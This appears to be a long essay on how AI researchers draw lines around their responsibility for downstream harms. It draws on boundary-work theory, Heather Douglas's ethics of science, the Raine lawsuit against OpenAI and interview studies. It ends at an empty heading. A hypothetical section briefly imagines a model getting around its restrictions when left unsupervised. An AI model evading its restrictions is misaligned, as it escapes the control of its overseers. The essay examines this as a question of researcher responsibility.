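# How AI researchers draw the line between building capabilities and answering for consequences

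## Boundary-work: how scientists separate research from its uses

People who build artificial intelligence often have to say how responsible they are for what others do with it. The question comes up in interviews, legislative hearings, research papers and court, and researchers' answers vary widely. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that helps a language model follow long instructions. Her employer uses the method in a product, another firm builds a service on that product, and one of the firm's customers is harmed after relying on the service. The researcher never met the customer and had no say in the service, but it would have worked less well, or not at all, without her method.

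Work like hers is capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, as distinct from research on their safety or their effects on society. Much of it happens at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models. The harm in the example is a downstream risk, meaning possible harm that arises after the research is done, through use, misuse, failure or further development. Most people would want to draw a line somewhere between the training method and the customer where the researcher's responsibility ends. They would disagree about where, and the researcher has a greater stake in the answer than most.

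Scientists drew such lines long before AI. Sociologists call the practice boundary-work, meaning the way scientists describe science to the public to establish what belongs to it and what they are responsible for. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, introduced the idea while working on the old philosophical problem of what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper had proposed that a theory is scientific only if observation could refute it. Robert Merton had pointed to the norms of the scientific community, such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s many scholars thought that no such criterion worked. Gieryn noticed that people outside philosophy still make the distinction every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, for example, and funding agencies support some physicists but no psychics. So he asked how scientists draw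 the line in practice, and what they gain by it.

Gieryn argues that scientists build a boundary between science and some other activity by attributing selected characteristics to science, including to its methods, values, practitioners and way of organising work. They select the characteristics that make science compare well with the other activity. Gieryn treats this as a style of public speaking that scientists use in front of voters and politicians, and he compares it to the literary foil, as when Watson's presence helps readers know Sherlock Holmes better.

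Scientists do boundary-work on three kinds of occasion. One is when they want to extend their authority into areas that others control. John Tyndall, a lecturer at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money and university places for science. He faced two obstacles. The church had great prestige, and British engineers had built railways and steam engines without much help from scientists. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth having for its own sake, like the *Iliad*, when he contrasted it with engineering.

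Scientists also use boundary-work to shut out rivals who claim to be scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists pushed out the phrenologists, who judged character from bumps on the skull, by describing science in a way that excluded phrenology. People in AI also disagree about who is qualified to judge its risks.

The remaining occasion for boundary-work is protecting autonomy, which bears most directly on downstream risk. Once a profession has won authority and public money, it has to stop outsiders from telling it what to do with them. People tend to demand regulation when science has failed to deliver something the public wanted, or has delivered something the public fears. Scientists then draw a line between producing knowledge and using it. Gieryn writes that this kind of boundary-work "exempts members from responsibility for consequences of their work" by blaming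 outside scapegoats.

### The 1982 report on secrecy

His example comes from the Cold War. Members of the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was building its military strength partly on American science, and they wanted tighter controls on what researchers could publish or say in front of foreigners. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, partly because Soviet and East European scientists would be in the audience. The National Academy of Sciences had meanwhile set up a panel, with members from science, industry and government, to assess how much damage open scientific communication did. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), came out in September.

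In Gieryn's account, the panel first defined a core of science: research done mainly in universities, which seeks knowledge for its own sake and produces theories and findings about nature. It placed practical know-how, the "recipes" from which a factory can make hardware, outside the core. The panel then argued that very little leaked from the core. American technology was reaching the Soviet military, it said, but mostly through legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal dealing by individuals and companies, and resale through other countries.

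Controls on universities would therefore fail to stop most of the leak, and they would also do harm. Good researchers would avoid militarily sensitive fields. Americans would lose touch with Soviet work in areas where the Soviets were strong, such as plasma physics, and mistakes would go uncorrected for longer. The country would stay safe by staying ahead, a strategy the panel called "security by accomplishment", and that depended on vigorous and open research. The panel then noted that federal funding for universities had, in constant dollars, "leveled off about 15 years ago", so they had trouble replacing obsolete equipment.

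Gieryn is interested in how the National Academies panel moves the line between basic and applied science depending on whether it is arguing for funding or against government control. When the panel wants to keep the government out of the universities, it separates basic research sharply from technology and treats the leaks as a problem of technology. But when it wants to remind legislators why universities deserve support, it describes basic research as the source of the country's technological lead and credits universities with creating "whole new fields of technology", including genetic engineering.

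This is a good observation, but Gieryn makes the National Academies panel's position look simpler and more self-serving than it was. He quotes its recommendation that no restrictions should apply to "any area of university research" but omits the rest of the sentence, which reads "be it basic or applied, unless it involves a technology meeting all" of four criteria. The technology had to be moving quickly from science to application, and it had to have direct military uses or involve production techniques with both military and civilian uses. It also had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term advantage and be unavailable from any country with looser controls. In this sentence, the panel protected scientists more by separating university research from other work than by separating basic from applied research, and it deliberately allowed an exception.

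Parts of microelectronics fell into a "gray area" where research merges into manufacturing. For such work, the National Academies panel was willing to let the government bar researchers of certain nationalities from a project and take 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but not veto it. The panel also warned that university scientists were moving closer to production know-how and that campuses might become better targets for spies. A group that cared only about its own autonomy would be unlikely to volunteer that warning. None of the panel's main recommendations asked for a larger research budget, although the surrounding argument did make a case for money. I think a weaker version of Gieryn's point still holds.

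The panel's line also influenced policy in 1985, when the administration cited the study in a directive, NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defined "fundamental research" as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and distinguished it from industrial development, design and production. Where national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to use formal classification and decide on it before awarding the grant. Unclassified work was to stay free of restrictions except those required by existing statutes. On paper, this gave scientists more freedom than their own panel had asked for, since the panel had been willing to accept limits on some unclassified work.

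### Why this is not simply lying

Sociologists had two standard explanations for why a profession describes itself in ways that do not quite fit together. The strain theory, which goes back to Talcott Parsons, holds that people caught between conflicting demands come up with ideas that smooth the conflict over. The interest theory, from Marx and Karl Mannheim, holds that groups use ideas as weapons in pursuing power or money. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had already suggested that both could be true at once, and Gieryn uses them to explain different things. Strain explains why scientists always have more than one honest description of science available, since science really is both theoretical and empirical, both pure and applied. Interest explains which description they use on a given occasion.

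For this reason he refuses to accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of bad faith. They said true things about science and chose the ones that suited the occasion. Dismissing all of it as fraud would require assuming "an unrealistically gullible public" and a thoroughly cynical profession. But honest ambivalence isn't a full explanation either, because scientists compete for money and authority like anybody else.

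The same mixture could arise in AI. A researcher at a frontier lab may sincerely believe that her work will help cure diseases and also that she is only improving a general tool that others decide how to use. Both descriptions are partly true, but the first is more useful to her when she is recruiting a colleague, and the second when a journalist asks about an accident.

### Whether the line moves

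Gieryn's cases suggest a fairly simple test for boundary-work, which is to compare where one speaker draws the line between "ours" and "theirs" for the same piece of work on two occasions with different audiences or stakes. If the line moves and the work hasn't changed, the change of occasion probably moved it. A line deserves more trust if it stays in place when that works against the speaker's interests. The 1982 panel does badly on consistency but better on holding to a line against its interests, because it kept its gray area even though the gray area was a concession. The test can mislead, since a line may also stay in place because the speaker's interests never changed.

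Courtrooms are a good place to apply the idea of boundary-work. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) argued that science gains its credibility largely after its claims have left the laboratory, in places such as courtrooms and boardrooms. AI companies must now say in the same settings what their products did and did not do. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a California high school student who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had coached him. OpenAI filed its response on November 25.

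In that filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If anything could be called a cause, the company's lawyers argued, the harm resulted in whole or in part from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted by Futurism. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they also pointed out that the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and that users had agreed not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

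The two claims put the line in different places. The company takes credit for ChatGPT's referrals to help as the product's doing, but names the user as the cause of the exchanges that the family blames. The product, user, chat history and court are the same in both claims, and the only difference is that one concerns a benefit and the other a harm.

That is a positive result, but not a very strong one. Lawyers for a defendant put forward every defence they have, including ones that apply only if the others fail, so a pleading isn't a researcher's considered view of responsibility. The two claims are also compatible. OpenAI's lawyers said that Raine had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. If that is right, the safeguards may have worked many times and the user may still have defeated them.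 The family answers that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. If that is right, part of the cause lies in decisions that people at the company made before Raine used the model.

The test cannot establish which of these accounts is right, because a line can be both convenient and correct. A locksmith, for example, has an interest in denying responsibility for burglaries and is usually right to deny it. The 1982 National Academies panel stood to gain from finding that universities leaked little, but it had also looked at the known cases of serious loss and seen "no documented examples" that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Its members cautioned that this did not prove that the Soviets had no intention of using that route.

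When the line between research and its uses moves, that justifies a closer look at where it moved. Whether the line is in the right place depends on other things, such as who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it. It also depends on whether a scientist's role can excuse anyone from the duties that everybody has, which the philosopher Heather Douglas denies.

### Drawing the line around responsibility itself

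The scientists in Gieryn's study argued about what counts as science, and their responsibilities shifted as a result. People can also argue about responsibilities directly, which Neudert, Smolka and Böschen (2024) call "responsibility boundary-work" in *The Limits of Responsibilization*. In their definition, people describe the future they hope for in ways that accept some responsibilities and deflect others, creating a boundary between demands they find acceptable and those they do not.

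The researchers studied NeuroSys, a publicly funded research cluster around Aachen in western Germany. Its members develop neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's neural networks and should run AI programs faster and on less energy. The region is giving up the lignite mining it long depended on, and some people there hope the cluster will bring jobs, which raised the question of what the scientists owed the region. Between August 2022 and May 2023, the researchers interviewed 29 people, most of them members or advisers of the cluster. They also attended meetings and read project documents. The cluster's grant paid for the study, and the cluster's coordinators commented on the article.

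Business representatives wanted researchers to think about products that local firms could sell fairly soon. Neudert and colleagues describe several ways to avoid that demand. Researchers could look beyond the region and argue that the real contest was between Europe and the United States or China. One senior researcher did not care whether a chip factory was built in Aachen, Belgium or the north of Spain. Researchers could also argue for a longer timescale, because the interesting task was to build a new way of doing AI from the ground up, which takes many years. Or they could appeal to the usual division of labour, in which scientists produce knowledge, companies turn it into products and public bodies provide good conditions for both. These arguments are all sensible, but they also relieve researchers of a duty that the business side was trying to give them. Business representatives tried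 to create that duty by talking about the region and the next few years.

The vaguest vision of the future was also useful, because it committed no one in particular and so everyone could agree with it. In their funding application, the cluster's leaders promised that "all competencies will be bundled in the region", without saying who would do the bundling. Neudert and colleagues interpret the impersonal grammar as a refusal to single anyone out.

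The study is a limited guide to AI risk because it covers a single cluster and its visions are composites that no one person held in pure form. The duties at issue also concerned jobs, regional companies and sustainability far more than harm to users or the public. Still, a capability researcher asked about harm could make the same moves just as effectively, by pointing to international competition, to benefits that lie decades away, or to governments whose job it is to regulate. The Aachen interviews show that a person can avoid a responsibility without denying it, by describing a future in which it belongs to someone else, but they don't show how often AI researchers do this.

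### Voicing concern and taking responsibility

If a change of emphasis can shift responsibility, then what people say about responsibility is poor evidence that they have accepted any. On the day of its court filing, OpenAI also published a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which called such cases "tragic and complex" and promised to handle them with "care, transparency, and respect". The company also expressed sympathy for the family and said it would keep improving its technology in line with its mission, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre recorded. There is no reason to doubt that the people who wrote this meant it, but a company can voice concern without changing its work.

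Taking responsibility means changing, delaying, disclosing or stopping work because of its likely effects, or accepting a penalty for them. A researcher who withholds a result because of what others might do with it has taken responsibility, even if she never tells anybody why. Voicing concern is not enough, however sincere or public it is, so signing an open letter about the dangers of AI does not count if the researcher carries on with the same experiments.

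On this definition, a person or company can take responsibility while denying blame. In a later update on its mental health work, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to strengthen ChatGPT's safeguards and reported that a court had brought a number of the lawsuits together in a single California proceeding. Stronger safeguards are a change to the work, so they count as taking responsibility if the company made them because of what the product might do to people, even if it goes on to win every case. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom tell whether a company changed a product to protect its users, to improve its position in court or to follow a plan it had made long before.

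## Whether a researcher's role excuses them from wider duties

A capability researcher who carries on exactly as before may believe that she has no responsibility to take. She might say that her job is to find out what works, and that other people decide what to do with it. Whether this is a good defence depends partly on what she means by "responsible", because the word has several senses and denying one can easily sound like denying them all.

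### What "responsible" can mean

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson quotes in *Responsibility*. The captain had role responsibility for his passengers and crew, meaning the duties that came with his position. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and lost the ship. He blamed the winter storms, a claim about causal responsibility, which weather can have as well as people. The courts held him legally responsible, so he could be punished and made to pay for the loss. Doctors had judged that he had capacity responsibility, meaning he could understand and control what he did.

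Hart's captain is also morally responsible for the deaths, meaning that people may rightly blame him. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI and treats causing a harm as necessary but not sufficient for blame or legal liability. So a researcher whose method ends up in a harmful product has not done wrong merely because the method contributed to the harm.

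Hart's list has no separate heading for the duties that everyone has whatever their job, which Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, calls general responsibilities. A passenger on the captain's ship has no duty to steer it but does have a duty not to smoke next to the fuel. Scientists also have role responsibilities, such as reporting data honestly, responding to valid criticism and reviewing colleagues' papers. Preventing misuse is not among them. A researcher who says that misuse is not her responsibility may be right about her role and still have a general duty to think about it, unless the role cancels that duty.

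Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, objects that Hart made too much of blame. Gardner thinks the more basic kind of responsibility is the ability to explain what one did, by justifying or excusing it. If that is right, a researcher can owe people an explanation of why she released a method even when nobody should blame her for the results.

### The case for exempting scientists

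Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known case for exemption in 1947, two years after the bombing of Hiroshima. He argued that understanding nature takes everything people have, so they can accept no handicaps in doing it, and "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". Douglas takes him to mean that scientific knowledge is valuable enough for society to give up its other moral claims on scientists. They would then be free to choose their own research and to ignore its effects outside science.

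The argument is stronger when it includes a division of labour. A physicist knows physics but has no special insight into how a government will use it. Voters and officials have the authority to decide on uses, so a scientist who withholds a result because she fears the consequences has privately made a decision that belongs to them. Bridgman still thought the consequences mattered. He wrote in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science* that technology increases our power over our environment and over each other, and that "it is up to us whether the use shall be beneficent or harmful".

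J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, reached a similar view, though with much more guilt. He wrote in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) that physicists "have known sin". But he also thought that scientists couldn't hope to judge what their research would eventually bring other people, except that sound research would bring knowledge. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science". He didn't object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he expected this to achieve very little beyond making them "properly uncomfortable". At worst, he thought, it gave them an excuse to meddle in subjects they knew nothing about.

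Anyone who wants scientists to worry more faces a serious challenge, because worrying may change nothing. But a division of labour that leaves other people to judge the consequences also has a weakness, because those people need time to do it. Bridgman himself observed that the time between a discovery and its application was getting shorter, partly because of economic competition.

### Douglas's argument

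Douglas rejects the exemption with an argument that has four premises:

1. Everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent.
2. A role can reduce that duty only where a social structure hands it to someone else.
3. Science has no structure that does this.
4. A structure that did it completely would end scientists' control over their own work.

Scientists must therefore carry the duty themselves or give up their autonomy.

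The definitions in the opening premise come from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Recklessness is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence is creating one that you should have noticed but did not. Douglas gives the example of someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear brush. He is negligent if he never thinks about how to control the fire and it burns the neighbour's land, and reckless if he knows it could spread and lights it anyway. In both cases he is to blame for the damage, even though he did not intend it.

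Knowingly taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unreasonable. Douglas says that speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital is a justified risk, while speeding for fun is not. So a researcher who knowingly takes a risk is not reckless if the likely good is large enough. People will disagree about what counts as large enough, particularly when those who would suffer the harm have no say in the decision.

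### What a researcher should have foreseen

Negligence is easy to judge with a brush fire because everybody knows that fire spreads. A new training method can cause harm only after a long series of choices by other people, and its inventor may have no idea what those choices will be. She can still be negligent without predicting them all, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen.

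Douglas thinks that this standard is easier to apply to scientists than to the general public. Scientists work in close-knit communities where they routinely discuss the implications of their work, argue about risk in journals, and write papers to persuade colleagues that their results matter. An investigator can therefore find out fairly easily whether a scientist should have seen a danger, or whether her colleagues saw it at the time. A researcher who tells a funder that her method will speed up drug discovery has also shown that she can think several steps ahead, so she is less convincing if she says such thinking is impossible when someone asks about harm.

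A close-knit community can have a shared blind spot. If nobody in a field talks about misuse, a researcher who never thinks about it is behaving normally for that field. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, points to work by Merel Lefevere and Eric Schliesser on how responsible individual scientists can make harmful decisions by following their community's standards. The community's habits are good evidence of what a researcher could have known, but they shouldn't determine how much care she owed.

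Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, offers a better test for people who work in organisations. An executive can be responsible for a drilling crew skipping a procedure if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the company rewarded crews for finishing fast. He need not have foreseen that specific mistake. Likewise, an AI researcher can predict that some customers will try to misuse a system, even if she cannot predict which ones.

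Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me* that Hart based responsibility for negligence on a person's mental capacity to do what the law required. On that view, people are not to blame for missing what they were unable to see. Oppenheimer is right about effects decades away, which fall outside a researcher's duty, but he gives no reason to ignore nearer ones.

### Who else would do it

Roles usually add to people's duties. New parents acquire duties to their children and keep the duties they already had. Douglas accepts that the defence lawyer is an exception. A lawyer whose client admits to a past crime has no obligation to report it, although Douglas thinks most other people would be obliged to. The exception is tolerable because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. It is also narrow, since it releases the lawyer from only one duty.

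Bridgman gives a different reason for exempting scientists, which is the value of what they produce. Douglas replies that if knowledge outranked everything else, people would willingly hand over their children for biochemical tests to learn what chemicals do to the human body. Nobody is willing to do that, which defeats the claim that truth trumps all other values. But a more moderate follower of Bridgman could accept strict limits on how scientists run experiments and still deny that they are responsible for what others do with the results. To answer this view, Douglas has to rely on the claim that nobody else can take on that responsibility.

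One objection to giving researchers wider duties is that legislatures, regulators, courts and companies already make decisions about technology. Douglas grants that outsiders may be able to control technology, but she thinks they have far less control over knowledge, which can change people's options and their view of themselves simply by existing. Scientists also make many choices deep inside a project, such as how to classify ambiguous data, that readers of the final paper may never learn about.

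Douglas's best example is the first test of a plutonium bomb. Some physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe worked on the problem before the test and concluded that this could not happen. Probably no one outside the project could have raised the question, let alone answered it. But such a check may cover very little. Bethe's calculation was about an accident, not about whether anyone should use the bomb as intended, a question Douglas deliberately leaves aside.

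In AI, the claim that outsiders come too late to control the consequences of research is much more plausible for openly published methods than for secret ones. If a method exists only inside a company's product, the company can still refuse customers or withdraw the product after the research is finished. It loses most of that control once it publishes the method.

Even in ordinary science, researchers can transfer part of the duty to others. Ethics review boards already share it when research involves human subjects, and Douglas approves of this. But a board typically reviews a project at a single stage. To take over the whole duty, a body would have to follow the research at every stage and have the authority to change scientists' choices as they made them. Douglas thinks such oversight would destroy what was left of scientific autonomy.

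Douglas observes in a footnote, however, that ethics review protects scientists' autonomy in the long run, because it spares them a heavy burden and keeps unwanted scrutiny out. If that is true, accepting some oversight can leave scientists freer than refusing it, and the choice between carrying the duty and giving up control is less stark. Her weaker conclusion, that scientists must carry "at least some" of the duty, still holds, but how much they must carry depends on how good the other arrangements are.

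### When hundreds of people contribute

Douglas mostly writes about "the scientist", but a large AI model is the work of many people, and any one of them can blame the others. Thompson, a political theorist, calls this the problem of many hands. Blaming individuals for what an organisation did may mean punishing people who could not have prevented it, while blaming only the organisation either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all, regardless of what each did.

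Thompson thinks that individual responsibility goes further than people in organisations like to admit. Responsibility is easier to assign when the outcome is described precisely. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but somebody may well be responsible for not taking the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no researcher is responsible for "the effects of AI", but one of them may be responsible for deciding to skip a test. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it, because it would excuse everyone involved.

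Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, concedes that an organisation can do more damage than the combined wrongdoing of its members. He proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design, so that they have to look for structural faults and recommend changes. This requires knowing who did what. He criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without saying who should have shared it, because a reformer could not tell which job to change. The Aachen chip cluster's funding application has the same omission.

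Politi goes further and argues that research groups, rather than individual scientists, are the primary bearers of science's responsibilities. He criticises Douglas for being too individualistic. Scientists lack the time and often the skill to do everything that people now ask of them, but a group can divide the work. He uses an example from the philosopher Kristina Rolin, in which someone is drowning at a beach. Everyone there has a duty to help, but more of them may drown if they all jump in, so we give the duty to a lifeguard.

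When one person is given responsibility for ethics, everybody else may stop paying attention to it. Politi cites studies of laboratories that met their funders' demands by hiring an ethicist and leaving the ethics to that person. To prevent this, he borrows the idea of membership duties from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. Under these duties, group members without a special role must still check that the person who has it is doing the job, and take further action if not.

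This is a sensible middle position, but Politi designed it mainly to direct research towards socially desirable ends, and he leaves most harm prevention to existing codes and ethics committees. He also presents his account as an ideal and has not tested whether groups organised this way behave any better. Still, the duty to check seems at least as strong when a failure could hurt people. If so, he and Douglas disagree less than he suggests. Both think a scientist stays responsible after involving others, but Politi would often let her check on someone else's judgement where Douglas would expect her to exercise her own.

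### Changed expectations

Professional bodies have largely moved away from Bridgman's view. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, describes recent statements in which these bodies expect scientists to benefit humanity, as well as communicate their results and treat experimental subjects ethically. The statements join social responsibility to the freedom to do research, which the predominant view in the second half of the twentieth century had set against each other. The International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2020) describes the same shift and calls freedom and responsibility interdependent.

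These statements are evidence of what scientific organisations now say in public, and weaker evidence of what scientists do. They may also be a more generous kind of boundary-work, since a profession that promises to behave responsibly has a good argument for being left alone. Douglas made that argument openly in 2003, writing that scientists could keep their autonomy only by meeting their responsibilities.

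Douglas says institutions have not caught up, because many of the systems for overseeing research date from the older view. In a passage that Politi quotes, she still thinks that freedom and responsibility must ultimately rest with the individual. More recently, she has also called for stronger institutional structures to support scientists, according to The HPS Podcast's *Heather Douglas on Rethinking Science's Social Contract*.

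### A researcher whose company has a safety team

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab finds a way to make a model work for much longer without supervision. Her company has a safety team, and her manager tells her to leave the risks to them. Whether she is in the defence lawyer's position, where someone else has taken on the duty, depends on what the team can do.

The team would need to know what the researcher knows, including the shortcuts she took, the runs she abandoned and the odd behaviour she saw once and could not reproduce. If the team sees only a finished model shortly before launch, it cannot weigh dangers that nobody has mentioned. It would also need the authority to change or stop the work. If it can only give advice, the duty lies with whoever can ignore that advice. And it would have to be involved throughout, because she makes many of the important choices, such as what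 behaviour to reward in training, long before there is a model to test.

Thompson adds that overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, and that these requirements conflict, since people learn how an organisation works by getting close to their colleagues. A company's own safety team is well placed to learn this, but its budget may depend on the managers who want to launch. A defence lawyer can leave the detection of crime to others because they don't work for the defence, whereas a safety team that answers to the head of product lacks that independence.

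The team must also be able to do its job. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the available support and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a team must find every serious danger and also approve the model by Friday, its role fails to meet at least one of these criteria. The team may then become what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that began elsewhere. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

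If the company instead gives the team everything it needs, Douglas would expect the researcher to lose her autonomy. But an employee has already given up much of it, since her employer can choose her projects and decide whether she publishes. A company might therefore be able to build the kind of oversight that Douglas thought would ruin academic science, and the researcher would lose less from it than Bridgman would.

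A junior researcher keeps some duties even when a safety team is responsible for a problem. In a surgical case described by Physician's Weekly, the nurses had protocols for counting sponges, but the court held that the surgeon could not delegate his own duty to verify that none remained in the patient. He had to make sure that the nurses counted well enough for him to rely on the result. A junior researcher has much less power over a safety team than a surgeon has in an operating theatre, so it would be unfair to expect as much of her. She can still tell the team what she knows, find out whether it has looked into the problem, and object if it has not.

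A researcher may feel that she has no choice about parts of her work. Thompson doesn't take officials literally when they say they had no choice, because they usually mean that they disliked all of their options. Whether the excuse holds depends on which alternatives she realistically had. She could lose her job for refusing to work on a method, but she could normally write down a risk and send it to the team with little trouble.

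If a researcher never checks what her model does when left unsupervised, and a competent colleague would have checked, she is negligent. If she sees it get around its restrictions, knows that this poses a serious risk and hands the model over without reporting it, she is reckless, whether or not there is a safety team. If she reports what she saw and a team with real authority investigates properly and clears the model, she has probably done her part, even if her method later contributes to harm. Her responsibility is harder to judge if the team asks for a delay and managers overrule it. They may have good reasons, and she can ask for them. But if they can't give any and she carries on, she can no longer say that she left the risks to the people responsible for handling them.

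## What AI researchers say about their own responsibility

The researcher with the safety team is hypothetical, but social scientists have asked many real researchers similar questions. Most of the long interviews took place between 2018 and 2023, when the systems these researchers worked on were much weaker than today's, so the interviews are partly out of date. Three of the five main studies covered only academics. Surveys are more recent and reach thousands of people, but they provide much less detail about each person's views.

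### Relying on someone else

Computer scientists seem to agree readily that they should think about the harm their work could do. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They usually thought about consequences when a grant application or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

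Many of the researchers assumed someone else was dealing with the problem. PhD students relied on their supervisors to spot dangers, while several professors thought students were well prepared because most now take ethics courses. Others relied on the institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects at American universities. One thought unintended consequences fell under the board's jurisdiction, but the federal rule governing these boards bars them from reviewing a study's effects on society. By Douglas's standard, these researchers still had a duty to consider those effects, because the board had no authority to take it on.

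Other participants thought their work was too well-intentioned or too obscure to do harm. One said that her research aimed to reduce an existing problem, so it made no sense for her to worry about negative consequences. A PhD student who worked on language models said that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news probably wouldn't use his. He had also contributed to a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people. He had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us", which suggests that the funder, at least, intended this consequence.

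Some participants went beyond voicing concern and took responsibility by changing their research plans. Eighteen had seen their research have unintended effects, and three described dropping a project or an idea because of them. One of the three changed topics after reading what people on Reddit said about her work.

The sample is small, and everyone in it had agreed to talk about unintended consequences, so the participants may be more conscientious than others in their field. The bluntest refusals of responsibility also came second-hand, from participants who said some of their colleagues thought scientists should do the research and leave its broader impacts to policymakers.

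### Basic research and finished products

People who do basic research have trouble saying what they could be responsible for. At a German cluster that studies the principles of intelligence, 21 researchers discussed this in seven focus groups. When interviewers asked about the best possible outcome of their projects, the researchers mostly named a better model or a more efficient experiment and said little about society. One PhD student hoped for a few interesting insights into human cognition and pointed out that nobody in the project was building a self-driving car.

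The German researchers also thought that responsibility depended on timing. During a project, nobody could know what would come of it, and after publication, other people decided what to do with the results. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they leave no point at which the researcher is responsible. Several participants did accept duties to work carefully, publish openly and treat experimental subjects well, but these are role responsibilities and don't cover misuse.

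One professor took a less comfortable view, tracing a path from small contributions to face and emotion recognition, like those of the professor's own group, to street cameras that a government uses to control people. In the professor's view, no single project made the difference, but individual behaviour still mattered, as it does when people give up meat or driving. It is unclear how many others privately agreed. The focus groups put professors together with their own PhD students, and the interviewers were colleagues from the same cluster, so some participants may have been less frank than they would have been alone.

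Engineers who build working software tend to draw the line between their component and the product it ends up in. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build AI systems from existing modules, many of which have already passed through several hands. The maintainer of a general-purpose module often can't tell which products will use it, and a product's builder may have had no say in how the module works. The engineers often thought that questions in responsible AI guidelines about how a system might cause harm were beyond their power or competence, or not theirs to answer. They saw answering them as a job for the next or previous person in the chain.

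Thompson's problem of many hands mostly concerns people inside one organisation. In a supply chain, the people work for different organisations, so no manager is in charge of all of them. Widder and Nafus partly blame the guidelines, because a checklist covering the whole system assumes that somebody can see and control all of it. They would rather start from an engineer's actual position and ask what she owes to the people she deals with, inside and outside the chain.

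Their explanation is still influential. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) uses these interviews to explain how modular work can spread responsibility so thinly that people ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. But the explanation's influence doesn't show whether engineers would give the same answers now.

Contact with users doesn't necessarily lead developers to take more responsibility for the consequences of their work. One developer in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) worked on healthcare AI and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. The others were also committed to preventing harm, but thought about responsibility mainly in terms of contracts, customers and regulations. They all still left the main responsibility with the user.

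### Ethical research and ethical use

*Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence Health Research* (Samuel, Chubb and Derrick, 2021) is based on interviews with 18 people in Britain and Canada who applied AI to population health. When asked about the ethics of their own research, they talked mostly about data, including privacy, consent and secure storage. One had no serious concerns, "mainly because the data I used is anonymised". They worried much more about what AI might do in hospitals and public health agencies, but saw this as a separate matter that their ethics committees didn't cover.

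Samuel and colleagues think the researchers learned this division partly from the committees. Only two interviewees said that a committee had asked for information about the AI software, while questions about data were routine. One interviewee noted that if an official decides which town should get Ebola vaccines, we can ask whether that person acted ethically, but if an algorithm decides, the ethical question may be about an assumption that a programmer made without realising it. A committee that only checks whether the data is anonymous will not find that assumption.

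When the interviewers asked directly, all 18 researchers said they felt responsible for how society used their work. They mostly meant technical work, such as validating a model, making it explainable and publishing the code. Even this was hard, because funders preferred novelty to validation and some journals didn't insist on it. One researcher said, "If it's voluntary then no-one will do it".

Unlike the American computer scientists who trusted their review boards, these health researchers knew that nobody was overseeing the use of their research outside the clinic, and many wanted somebody to. Four compared the situation to medicine before drug regulation. The participants had volunteered, however, and Samuel and colleagues warn against generalising beyond population health.

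### When creators take the problem on

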